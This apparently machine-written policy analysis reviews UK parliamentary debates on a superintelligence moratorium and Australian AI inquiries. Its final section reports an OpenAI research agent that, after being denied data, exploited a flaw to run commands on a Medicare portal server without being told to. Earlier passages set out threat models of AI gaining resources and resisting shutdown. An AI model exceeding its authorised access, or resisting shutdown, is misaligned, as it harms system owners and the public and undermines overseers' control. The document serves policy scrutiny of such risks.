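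By the end of November the institute had conceded much of the critics' case. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Narayan's statement had also described incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, in which agents took consequential actions that their operators never intended. The claim that nobody can prove control is weaker than the claim that nobody has any method for it, but it is enough for supporters of a moratorium, who want development to wait until somebody has the proof.

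### From losing control to extinction

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, gave the fullest account of how superintelligence could kill everyone. He said an AI that redesigns itself could improve too fast for people to intervene. It could also learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it reach its goals, and then acquire them at humanity's expense. He cited a 2022 survey in which most AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Fairfax quoted an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent from the head of Anthropic. Nobody can check these numbers, or Ord's. Strasburger made a better point when he said that even a 1 per cent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry.

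Some of the peers' evidence concerned people misusing AI that they control, rather than AI escaping human control. Hunt quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on individuals using powerful AI to develop biological weapons that could kill millions. Such misuse could happen well before superintelligence, and a moratorium that began at superintelligence would then come too late to prevent it.

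None of the peers argued that extinction was impossible. Bennett warned of a nearer danger, reliance on AI that needs electricity and data cables, and cited the 45,000 Berlin households that had just lost power, many of them for days. The House of Lords Library briefing notes that the harm would depend on a system's powers and objectives, and that the existential scenario assumes AI has control over things like weapons or financial systems. Keeping AI away from such systems would be a less disruptive safeguard than a moratorium, but it would work only if a superintelligent system could not gain access by itself.

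Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour former defence secretary who had asked about regulators on 26 January, later compared AI with the first nuclear test. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he recalls that some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that AI scientists have found no such reassurance. That is true, but the physicists had a good theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. The lack of a calculation shows how little anyone knows, and the risk could be high or low.

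### Rivals and cheats

Lord Markham, a Conservative former health minister, gave the fullest version of the objection that rivals would not stop. He argued that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium, huge plants and the resources of a state, all of which other countries can observe. Superintelligence would need far less and be much easier to hide. If it is as powerful as people fear, he said, whoever builds it first probably wins everything. A one-sided moratorium would therefore restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. Camrose had made a similar point on 8 January by quoting Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

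Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so Markham was partly attacking a proposal that Hunt had not made, although Fairfax and Browne also wanted Britain to ban development at home. But an international ban has much the same weakness if superintelligence is easy to hide, because some countries could secretly continue while others complied.

Goldsmith had come closest to a practical answer on 8 January. Advanced AI depends on state-of-the-art chips, which are made with a small number of lithography machines and end up in massive data centres, and governments could monitor each of these. While that remains true, al-Qaeda could not plausibly build superintelligence, and the rivals that matter are a few rich states and companies. This may change if developers learn to train equally capable models on fewer chips, which would leave inspectors with less to find.

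Hunt replied that no country wants to lose control of its military systems or infrastructure, and Browne has since argued that no state gains from anyone building a technology that nobody can control. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the winner of Markham's race could control what it had built. If nobody can, coming first brings no advantage, and governments mainly need reassurance that their rivals understand this too. But a government that thinks it could keep control, and that its rivals couldn't, has a strong reason to build first and to cheat on any treaty. Markham wanted almost unlimited spending on monitoring and on research into kill switches, which suggests that he thought the West had a reasonable chance of keeping control.

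Supporters pointed to past treaties. Hunt mentioned a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, probably the 1987 agreement that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 per cent of countries have ratified. The missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Clement-Jones said that every country signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol still came into force quickly and worked, partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

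Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but saw no prospect of one while Donald Trump was in the White House. Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced. In June, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Labour peer Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe told the minister that any agreement depended on China and on Americans who would rather lead the world than regulate AI internationally. Hunt and Foster were encouraged by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

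### Britain's standing

The argument that Britain should act as convenor rests mainly on the Bletchley summit. Foster thought the summit had given Britain convening power, and suggested starting with the Commonwealth. Lloyd said that Britain already coordinated a network through which ten members shared methods of evaluating AI. But sharing methods is much easier than agreeing to stop, and China was not among the members she named.

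Clement-Jones reminded peers that Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. In a letter to another peer, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. That is a reasonable explanation, but the same letter promised AI legislation that has yet to appear. Britain also has limited leverage over AI companies. Leong acknowledged on 8 January that American firms provide most of today's frontier capability.

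The position has since improved. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to reach a deal on AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues this gives Britain a chance to lead if it wins the support of both the United States and China.

### What a halt would cost

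Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, asked Lloyd to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, arguing that inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". Lord Patel, a crossbencher and doctor, said scientists need to learn how the body's proteins cause or prevent disease, and he thought they could do so quickly only if AI kept developing. If a ten-year halt on superintelligence delayed the cure for a disease by ten years, people would die of it who could otherwise have been saved. Those deaths would be certain, whereas extinction might not have happened even without the halt.

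Supporters of a halt could reply with Tarassenko's distinction between narrow and general AI, though he did not support a halt. A narrow system solved protein folding, Patel's example, and a ban on general superintelligence would still allow such systems. The loss to medicine would depend on whether narrow systems and general models below the limit could do most of the research, and nobody in the chamber offered evidence on that.

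There are economic costs too. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, understood the fear that strict laws would send technologists and growth elsewhere. LeCun told the parliamentary group that regulating research would stop innovators from exchanging data, kill open-source AI and let the biggest companies shape the rules in their favour. But Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that businesses had to keep preparing for regulation that never came, and Clement-Jones said that people would stop adopting AI if they doubted that humans controlled it. These are good arguments for clear rules on AI products, but they do not show that a ban would do little economic harm, since nobody can adopt a product that the law forbids.

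### What the comparisons imply

Peers cited nuclear weapons in support of opposite policies. Hunt argued that the Cold War showed enemies can sign treaties, while Markham pointed to North Korea as evidence that some states evade them. Browne thinks superintelligence is worse than a nuclear bomb, because a bomb cannot copy itself or resist being shut down, and he wants it prohibited. Patel suggested in June that the world should regulate AI by class of risk, as it does atomic energy, allowing most uses and restricting a few.

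Harding preferred the example of embryo research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of the new fertility science. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research. Scientists could then keep them alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted a similar inquiry into what AI should do, because the AI Security Institute studies only what AI can do. Hunt used the example to support his moratorium, but Tarassenko wanted a commission instead.

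A Warnock-style limit would work less well for superintelligence, because a British limit would protect nobody if another country built it. The embryo rule was worth having even if other countries ignored it, since an embryo on its fifteenth day in a foreign laboratory was no danger to anyone in Britain. Warnock's route was also slow. Parliament passed the resulting law in 1990, eight years after the inquiry began. At that speed, a commission that started in early 2026 would lead to a law in 2034, four years after the date Fairfax feared.

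Foster and Baroness Browning, a Conservative, argued that Parliament had tackled the harms of social media and the internet too late, and that it should act on AI before the damage is done. Parliament did pass the Online Safety Act, but Stevenson doubted that Ofcom, the regulator, could meet its current obligations, let alone take on superintelligence. The comparison with social media supports regulating early and funding a capable regulator, but it gives little support for a halt.

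The Bishop of Hereford credited Thomas Aquinas with the line that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices as well as virtues. Church Times' *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026) repeated the attribution. René Descartes actually wrote the line, in the same 1637 book as "I think, therefore I am", which Patel quoted later in the debate.

The bishop argued that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, so a moratorium should last until developers can build those virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely. Engineers could test for safe shutdown, but nobody knows how to test a machine for love, so these conditions might make the moratorium permanent.

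### What ministers said and left unsaid

Leong and Lloyd each time gave much the same reply, that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, the AI Security Institute would study frontier AI, and Britain would work with its partners. Clement-Jones interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. On 29 January Clement-Jones put the objection more fully, saying that nobody could regulate sector by sector the use of something more intelligent than the regulator, but Lloyd did not answer it.

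Lloyd had written in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In the moratorium debate, she never used the word "moratorium" and argued that being a global leader in developing AI would keep Britain safest. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) described this as a way to dismiss Hunt's call. Lloyd's argument resembles Markham's, and both assume that whoever leads can keep control. Neither minister used the word "extinction" on any of the four occasions.

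On 3 February, Leong told Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected in the next couple of years, though he had not said that. Leong was also imprecise about a figure. In January he had said that the institute had tested more than 30 models since it began, but he now said that it had run more than 30 tests in the last couple of months.

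Several direct questions got no direct answer:

| Date | Peer | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Fairfax | Will the government recognise an extinction threat? | Leong said that there was debate about timelines |
| 26 January | Harding | Will it set up a Warnock-style commission? | Lloyd described the AI Security Institute's research |
| 26 January | Clement-Jones | Where is the promised consultation on binding rules? | Lloyd would not speculate about legislation |
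| 29 January | Tarassenko | When will it consult on general AI? | Lloyd promised to keep the House updated |
| 3 February | Clement-Jones | When will Britain ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention? | Leong listed the international bodies Britain works with |
| 3 February | Viscount Colville | Will developers have to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, as in California? | Leong talked about skills and start-ups |

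The government still had no AI bill by the summer. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister promising in July to legislate "where we need to". In September, Goldsmith asked about talks with other governments on superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned shared research and testing but no treaty.

The tone changed on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposal was close to the international agreement on safe and controllable development that Hunt had wanted, but it did not include the halt. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that such an agreement would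 come before any dedicated British law. The summer's incidents with AI agents are more likely to have caused the change than speeches from ten months earlier.

### Who spoke, and for whom

Ten peers spoke on 29 January, besides the minister:

| Group | For a moratorium | Desirable, but not possible soon | Would not work | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Hunt | | | Stevenson |
| Conservative | | Neville-Jones | | Markham |
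| Liberal Democrat | Strasburger, Clement-Jones | | | |
| Crossbench | | | Tarassenko, Patel | |
| Bishops | Hereford | | | |
| Non-affiliated | Foster | | | |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A stricter count might classify Markham or Clement-Jones differently, because Markham objected specifically to a one-sided moratorium and Clement-Jones backed a prohibition that would last until scientists agreed on how to build superintelligence safely. Peers' positions seem to depend little on party. No Conservative supported a moratorium that day, but Fairfax and Goldsmith, both Conservatives, had called for a prohibition three weeks earlier.

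The count is a poor guide to opinion in the Lords. Peers chose whether to speak, and those who fear superintelligence have more reason to speak in a Thursday afternoon debate than those who dismiss the idea. Peers also have no constituents, so they can more easily take up a remote danger, but ministers can also more easily ignore them. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a peer asked in October for a regular slot for questions on AI and was told that the House had no plans for one. Future debates will therefore depend on a few interested members continuing to ask for them.

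Some MPs want the same things. In October, Mansfield (2026) reported that the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake would ask the government to restrict superintelligent AI and pursue an international agreement (*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Stan (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including Foster and Goldsmith, have backed the Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI, but that the government does not support it (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

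## The Senate inquiry of 2024 and the government's reply

Australia's Senate gave a six-member committee eight months to study AI. The committee held six public hearings and received 245 written submissions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* (2024). It recommended a law that would have covered the most powerful models, though mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The government took 16 months to reply and did not take up the proposed law.

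### A committee on adopting AI

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Terms of Reference* (2024) lists seven topics, among them the benefits of AI for health and climate, the growth of a local industry, threats to democracy and the environmental impact. Another is risks and harms, "including bias, discrimination and error". The terms do not mention catastrophe, but the word "including" left senators free to hear about it. The Senate later moved the deadline from September to 26 November so that the committee could see whether AI had affected the American election, and the committee concluded that it mostly had not.

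The chair, Tony Sheldon, and Lisa Darmanin, who replaced Fatima Payman in July, were Labor senators. The other members were James McGrath and Linda Reynolds from the Coalition, the deputy chair, David Shoebridge, from the Greens, and the independent David Pocock (Parliament of Australia's *Members*). Labor's two votes were not enough to carry a report. In an undated media release, McGrath complained that Labor and the Greens had voted down a different inquiry, a joint committee of both houses that would have examined AI's threat to sovereignty and national security.

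Several people told the committee about catastrophic risk. The software engineer Hunter Jay was the bluntest, writing in a May 2024 submission, *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, that AI could kill everyone on earth before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. Jay added that existing systems posed no such risk and that the next generation probably wouldn't either. The charity Good Ancestors summarises its evidence on misuse and loss of control in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*.

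At a hearing in August, Soroush Pour, whose company tests AI models for labs and governments, warned of "grave risks to public safety" and asked for an Australian AI safety institute. Pour's company might have benefited from one, but Microsoft's witness also favoured an institute, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024). In May, Australia had joined other countries in committing to "create or expand" such bodies.

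The Law Council of Australia also told the committee about "existential risks", but it meant concerns about "what it means to be human", whereas the other submission used "existential" to refer to human extinction.

### Where the final report discusses catastrophe

The final report is 222 pages long, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). Its main passage on catastrophic risk takes up four paragraphs of the second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (Parliament of Australia), after longer passages on bias, transparency and privacy.

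The first of the four paragraphs defines frontier models as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". Its four examples are designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale, and evading human control. The committee therefore defines frontier models by how dangerous they are, whereas most people define them by how capable they are. Under this definition, the most capable model in the world would not be a frontier model if it were harmless, and nobody would know which models qualified until someone had tested them.

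The other three paragraphs describe the Bletchley Declaration, including its phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and what Australia promised by endorsing it. They draw heavily on Good Ancestors' submission.

The committee concluded that preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" was a "key consideration" for regulation. "Purposes" here means the aims of people, so the sentence covers misuse. The committee did not mention models that evade human control, one of its four examples, again in its conclusions.

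Some of the press made the report sound more alarming than it was. Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, opened by saying the inquiry had found that AI can cause "catastrophic harm", but the committee had only quoted the declaration. The same article shows that the chair, Sheldon, cared most about creative workers. Sheldon said they faced "the most imminent risk" and called the big technology companies "pirates" for training their models on other people's work.

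### Guardrails for uses or for models

While the inquiry was still running, the industry department released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs submission* dates the release to 5 September 2024. The guardrails were ten legal duties for companies that develop or deploy AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability. The department asked how to define "high-risk", whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk, and which of three kinds of law to use. Option 1 would write the guardrails into existing laws, one sector at a time. Option 2 would pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it. Option 3 would create a new AI Act for the whole economy.

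Much of this depended on whether the duties should apply to uses of AI or to models. A law about uses regulates AI only in high-risk settings. The department argued that harm often depends on context, since the same system can be nearly harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. Businesses tend to like laws about uses because they leave low-risk AI alone. A law about models puts duties on the developer because of what the model can do, even before anyone uses it. The European Union's AI Act does both. In an earlier government consultation, some submissions had warned that risk categories could miss unpredictable risks, especially from frontier models.

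The committee made 13 recommendations, and the first three are relevant to catastrophic risk. Recommendation 1 was to choose Option 3, a single AI act. The committee thought that adapting laws one by one would leave gaps, and that Parliament would have to keep updating many separate acts as the technology changed. It accepted that a single act might duplicate some existing rules. The companies developing general-purpose models tended to prefer adapting existing laws.

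Recommendation 2 was to define high-risk uses by general principles, along with a list of examples that regulators could go beyond. The principles would cover new uses that the list missed, and the examples would help businesses tell whether the law applied to them.

Recommendation 3 was to add general-purpose models to the list of high-risk uses. The wording is odd, because a language model isn't a use. In practice, the developer of a model like ChatGPT would have had duties regardless of what its customers did with it, so the law would have regulated models as well as uses.

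The committee made Recommendation 3 because of the companies' secrecy, market power and poor record of complying with rules, their use of copyrighted and personal data, the models' wide range of uses, and the companies' "disappointing avoidance" of questions. When the committee gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied training data, Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data. The committee's reasons had little to do with catastrophe, and the senators seem to have recommended the measure most relevant to catastrophic risk largely because Amazon, Google and Meta had frustrated them.

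### Homework and pathogens

Suppose a student working on a biology assignment asks a language model how viruses enter cells, and someone else asks it how to make a virus spread more easily.

A law that regulated only uses would not restrict the student, because homework help isn't high-risk. It could list the design of pathogens as a high-risk use, but a terrorist would ignore the requirement to assess risks. Biological weapons are already illegal, so the listing would add little. Only the developer could reduce the danger in advance, but the law would treat its product as a homework aid and would not require it to do so.

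A law that regulated models could require developers to find out, before release, whether a model gives real help with pathogens and, if it does, to fix the problem or withhold the model. Students could still use the model for homework, though it might occasionally refuse a legitimate question. Regulating models is the better approach to catastrophic risk.

Recommendation 3 would have been imprecise, however, because it covered every large language model. A modest model built by a university would have received the same label as the most capable model on the market. The committee reasoned that firms with the resources to develop these models could afford to comply. That is true of Google, but less obviously true of a start-up. A compute threshold, or a rule based on what the model can do, would cover fewer developers.

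The result also depends on what the tests look for. The department proposed testing that systems "perform as intended", and a model that explains virology clearly would pass. Testers would have to search for abilities nobody wants the model to have, and the law would have to specify what happens when they find one.

Australian law also has limited reach, because companies overseas build most of the leading models and a pathogen made abroad with a model banned in Australia could still spread here. Recommendation 3 would probably have reduced the danger only slightly unless larger countries had similar rules. Good Ancestors suggested changing Australia's import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. Screening would make a pathogen harder to build whichever model had helped to design it, so it complements either kind of AI law.

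### The dissent and the additional comments

McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but wanted it only as "a last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that such an act would inevitably hurt productivity, which was barely growing, and cited forecasts that AI could add up to $115 billion a year to the economy and create 200,000 jobs. They thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant because good enough principles would already cover everything on it.

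The argument that listing general-purpose models is redundant fails for the homework aid. Such a model is ordinarily used in harmless settings, so a principle about dangerous settings would not cover it.

The two senators called AI an "unprecedented" risk to national security, but they meant foreign agents using Australians' personal data to target them, along with scams and phishing. They also condemned the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy. This was an exaggeration, since the government had published a voluntary safety standard and the guardrails proposal only two months earlier. Their stronger evidence was the government's admission in January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI "before they occur". But that admission also weakens the senators' case for relying mainly on existing laws.

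In additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge criticised the report's focus on high-risk AI, which he thought had left mainstream uses without proper consideration. He wanted a national strategy. He also proposed protecting artists from unfair contracts, allowing fully automated government decisions only where they leave people better off, and limiting the environmental damage from data centres. He did not mention catastrophic risk.

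Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all 13 recommendations but wanted some of them to go "further, faster". With AI use growing and the consultation on guardrails finished, he asked for a guardrails law in the next sitting period. He also asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He quoted a Good Ancestors witness, who said a body was needed to think about "frontier safety risks" because the existing National AI Centre's job of promoting AI competes with safety. When told at the August hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their AI safety institutes, Pocock had said, "That seems very doable to me".

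The committee noted the calls for an institute but did not recommend one. Pocock's recommendation was the only one in the report or its attached comments that directly addressed frontier risk, and the government eventually acted on it.

### From guardrails to existing laws

In early 2024 the government had seemed likely to regulate. In its January statement, it listed frontier models among the gaps in Australian law and promised to support global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". The guardrails paper followed in September.

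By the middle of 2025 there was also pressure against regulation. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, published a report in August that Shoebridge described as an "anti-regulation push" (Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025)).

In October, the industry department asked agencies across the government to help it map the harms from AI, and the laws that covered them, for a report to Cabinet. The instructions appear in emails that the Department of Home Affairs released under freedom-of-information law. Agencies were to focus on "actualised" harms and were "not expected to consider future AI harms". They could include a harm seen only overseas if they thought it relevant to Australia.

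These instructions kept any AI catastrophe off the map until one had happened somewhere. The exercise was narrow, and the department said it was not a gap analysis. Officials may well have advised ministers on future risks in other papers, and much of the released file is blacked out. But a survey of AI harms that left out the worst ones by design was due to go to Cabinet a few weeks before the government published its National AI Plan.

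The plan, released on 2 December 2025, aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The Australian Government (2026) restated these three goals in its formal response to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, and said under the third that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The main new body, the AI Safety Institute that Charlton later described in Sydney, gets $29.8 million over four years.

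### What became of each recommendation

The government did not mark each recommendation as agreed, noted or rejected. It sorted them into seven themes and answered each group together, so readers have to work out its answers for themselves. These are the ones that bear on catastrophic risk:

| Recommendation | Request | Answer in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 | One AI law for high-risk uses | Keep building on existing laws |
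| Committee, 2 | Define "high-risk" by principles and examples | No definition |
| Committee, 3 | List general-purpose models as high-risk | No listing, but the institute will test frontier models |
| Pocock, 1 | A guardrails law in the next sitting period | No guardrails law |
| Pocock, 3 | Fund a national AI safety centre | Done, as the AI Safety Institute |

The government chose something weaker than any of its own three options. Even Option 1, which the committee had rejected as too piecemeal, would have made the guardrails compulsory by writing them into existing laws. In its response, the government promised changes on particular subjects, such as privacy, online safety and apps that create fake nude images, but did not mention the guardrails. The Labor government's position was closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the report of a committee chaired by a Labor senator. In September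 2026, the Australian Greens (2026) quoted Shoebridge's complaint that responsibility for AI was spread across the government and "a mosh mash of legislation", roughly as the committee had predicted.

Under this policy, the institute could test the homework aid, find that it helps people make pathogens, and warn ministers. But the institute is not a regulator, so it could not stop the developer from releasing the model. It might still persuade the developer not to release it, since a company has good reason to avoid a public warning from a government laboratory.

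### Whether the government ignored physical safety

Hunter Jay, who had written to the senators in 2024, wrote the fullest published criticism of the response, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. Jay welcomed the institute but argued that the government had left out the two most important kinds of risk. These were misuse, such as engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control, which Jay thought could arrive in two to five years. Jay compared the response to a report on adopting nuclear energy that left out physical safety.

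The criticism is only partly right about misuse. In the section on safety, the government wrote that the home affairs department was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and that AI would "almost certainly" amplify existing national security risks. It also wrote that its general crisis plan would apply to an AI incident. These are brief mentions in a long document, and none imposes a duty on any AI company, but they show that somebody in the government was working on the problem.

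Jay is right about loss of control. The government did not discuss whether people might become unable to direct or stop an AI system, or what it would do if that happened. Testing frontier models might reveal such a danger, but the response does not give this as a reason for testing them.

The committee made no recommendation about loss of control, so the government could argue that the inquiry was about adoption and that it had answered the questions it was asked. But the committee had cited catastrophic misuse as a key consideration, and the government's own January 2024 statement had gone further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was also in Canberra for meetings with the government on the day of the response, and Jay quotes him as saying, "The cyber risks are serious. The bio risks are serious."

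### Sixteen months

The government was due to reply within three months, by late February 2025, but replied more than a year late. The 2025 federal election explains some of the delay. The government may also have wanted to finish its plan first, but the response still came four months after the plan.

AI advanced in the meantime. When the committee reported, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had only just appeared. By early 2026 they were common, and general-purpose systems could solve graduate-level problems in mathematics and science, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*. The AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 also fell within the 16 months. By April 2026, Jay wrote, the newest models could find serious software vulnerabilities at scale, and Anthropic was giving its tools to defenders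 first so they could patch the flaws. The committee had listed exploiting such flaws as something a frontier model might do.

Britain's AI minister reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could finish reliably was doubling every five months. At that rate, it grew about ninefold between the committee's report and the government's reply.

The government's reply had not kept up with advances in AI. It cited an official 2025 study to reassure workers that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The study was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, a year before the Senate set up its committee.

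## The joint committee of 2026 and the breach of a Medicare portal

In April 2026 the Australian government still described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI. Over the following months, Parliament set up another AI committee, and the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory protections for AI safety and security, with a new regulator.

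| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 20 August | Parliament sets up the joint committee |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal |
| 14 September | Submissions to the committee close |
| 23 September | Albanese reveals the breach |
| 6 October | The committee questions AI companies in Sydney |
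| 12 October | The committee writes to Albanese with early advice |
| 10 November | Albanese announces mandatory protections |
| Late November | The committee publishes its final report |

### A committee with 102 days

Both houses voted on 20 August to establish the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's note to clients, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) observed that businesses already faced many AI inquiries. The committee was the idea of the opposition Coalition, which had also wanted a joint committee in 2024. In its *Joint statement joint select committee on AI* (2026), the Coalition welcomed the government's support and listed national security, productivity, living standards and the adequacy of existing laws among the subjects to examine.

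The new committee had to report by 30 November, which gave it 102 days, less than half the time the Senate had allowed for its 2024 inquiry. It had 14 terms of reference, twice as many as the Senate inquiry. Submissions closed after 25 days, according to a petition on GetUp, an Australian campaigning site. Almost everyone who met that deadline wrote without knowing about the Medicare breach, which became public nine days later. OpenAI already knew, because its security team had recorded the breach at least eight days before Parliament created the committee.

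### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal system without the safeguards that the company normally puts on public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then moved on to a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare public insurance scheme, publishes statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this account, based largely on government emails and text messages.

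The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. This type of flaw is serious because an intruder who can run commands on a server can often do much of what the server's own software can do. The agent used it to read parts of the site's internal programs and settings, list the files, and create and read back a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government said the agent had reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted data or given itself lasting access.

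The damage was therefore slight, and far from catastrophic. The breach is relevant to catastrophic risk because nobody had told the agent to break in. Someone gave it a routine research task, and after it was denied the data at one source, it forced its way into another. This was a real but much milder case of the problem Hill had illustrated with an imaginary health system that pursued a good goal by terrible means. When Charlton gave his reassuring speech in July, an agent had already been inside one of his own government's servers, though he could not have known it.

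There is no sign that the agent could have resisted being shut down, so this breach, like the one Sanders publicised, was not a loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI took weeks to notice what the agent had done, so the agent did not need to undermine the company's oversight.

By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Its review covered "billions" of agent runs, so perhaps fewer than one run in ten million ended this way. Even at that rate, a company that starts billions of runs will cause a hundred incidents, and each could do more harm as agents become more capable.

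### Why the government learned so late

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about 29 days after recording it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. This can explain only the 29 days, and it is a poor reason because anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. A two-line warning on 12 August would have let Services Australia fix the flaw while OpenAI kept investigating.

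The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI had sent its email to an address for public tip-offs, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email, even though the institute was supposed to be Australia's point of contact with frontier developers.

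The emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese announced it himself on 23 September. Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*, reported that Albanese had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that Albanese described the hack in a speech to the United Nations, and that three other government systems might have been affected. The delay annoyed Albanese as much as the breach did. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, described officials as furious that OpenAI had taken months to tell them.

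### What the companies conceded

Kwon flew in from the United States for the hearing on 6 October, but Altman did not. Pearlman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman thus avoided the full public glare. The committee had no practical way to compel an executive living overseas.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said that in future it would notify them even if it had only partial information, and would use channels that reached several parts of a government at once. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia. This is his most important admission, because it means that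 Australia's knowledge of the incident depended on the honesty of the company responsible.

Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", presumably to reassure. The remark suggests that the agent had no extraordinary hacking ability, but also that a fairly ordinary agent with an ordinary task can get into a government server. Kwon, whose company's agent had got in, sensibly advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, since other people might use agents to attack them deliberately.

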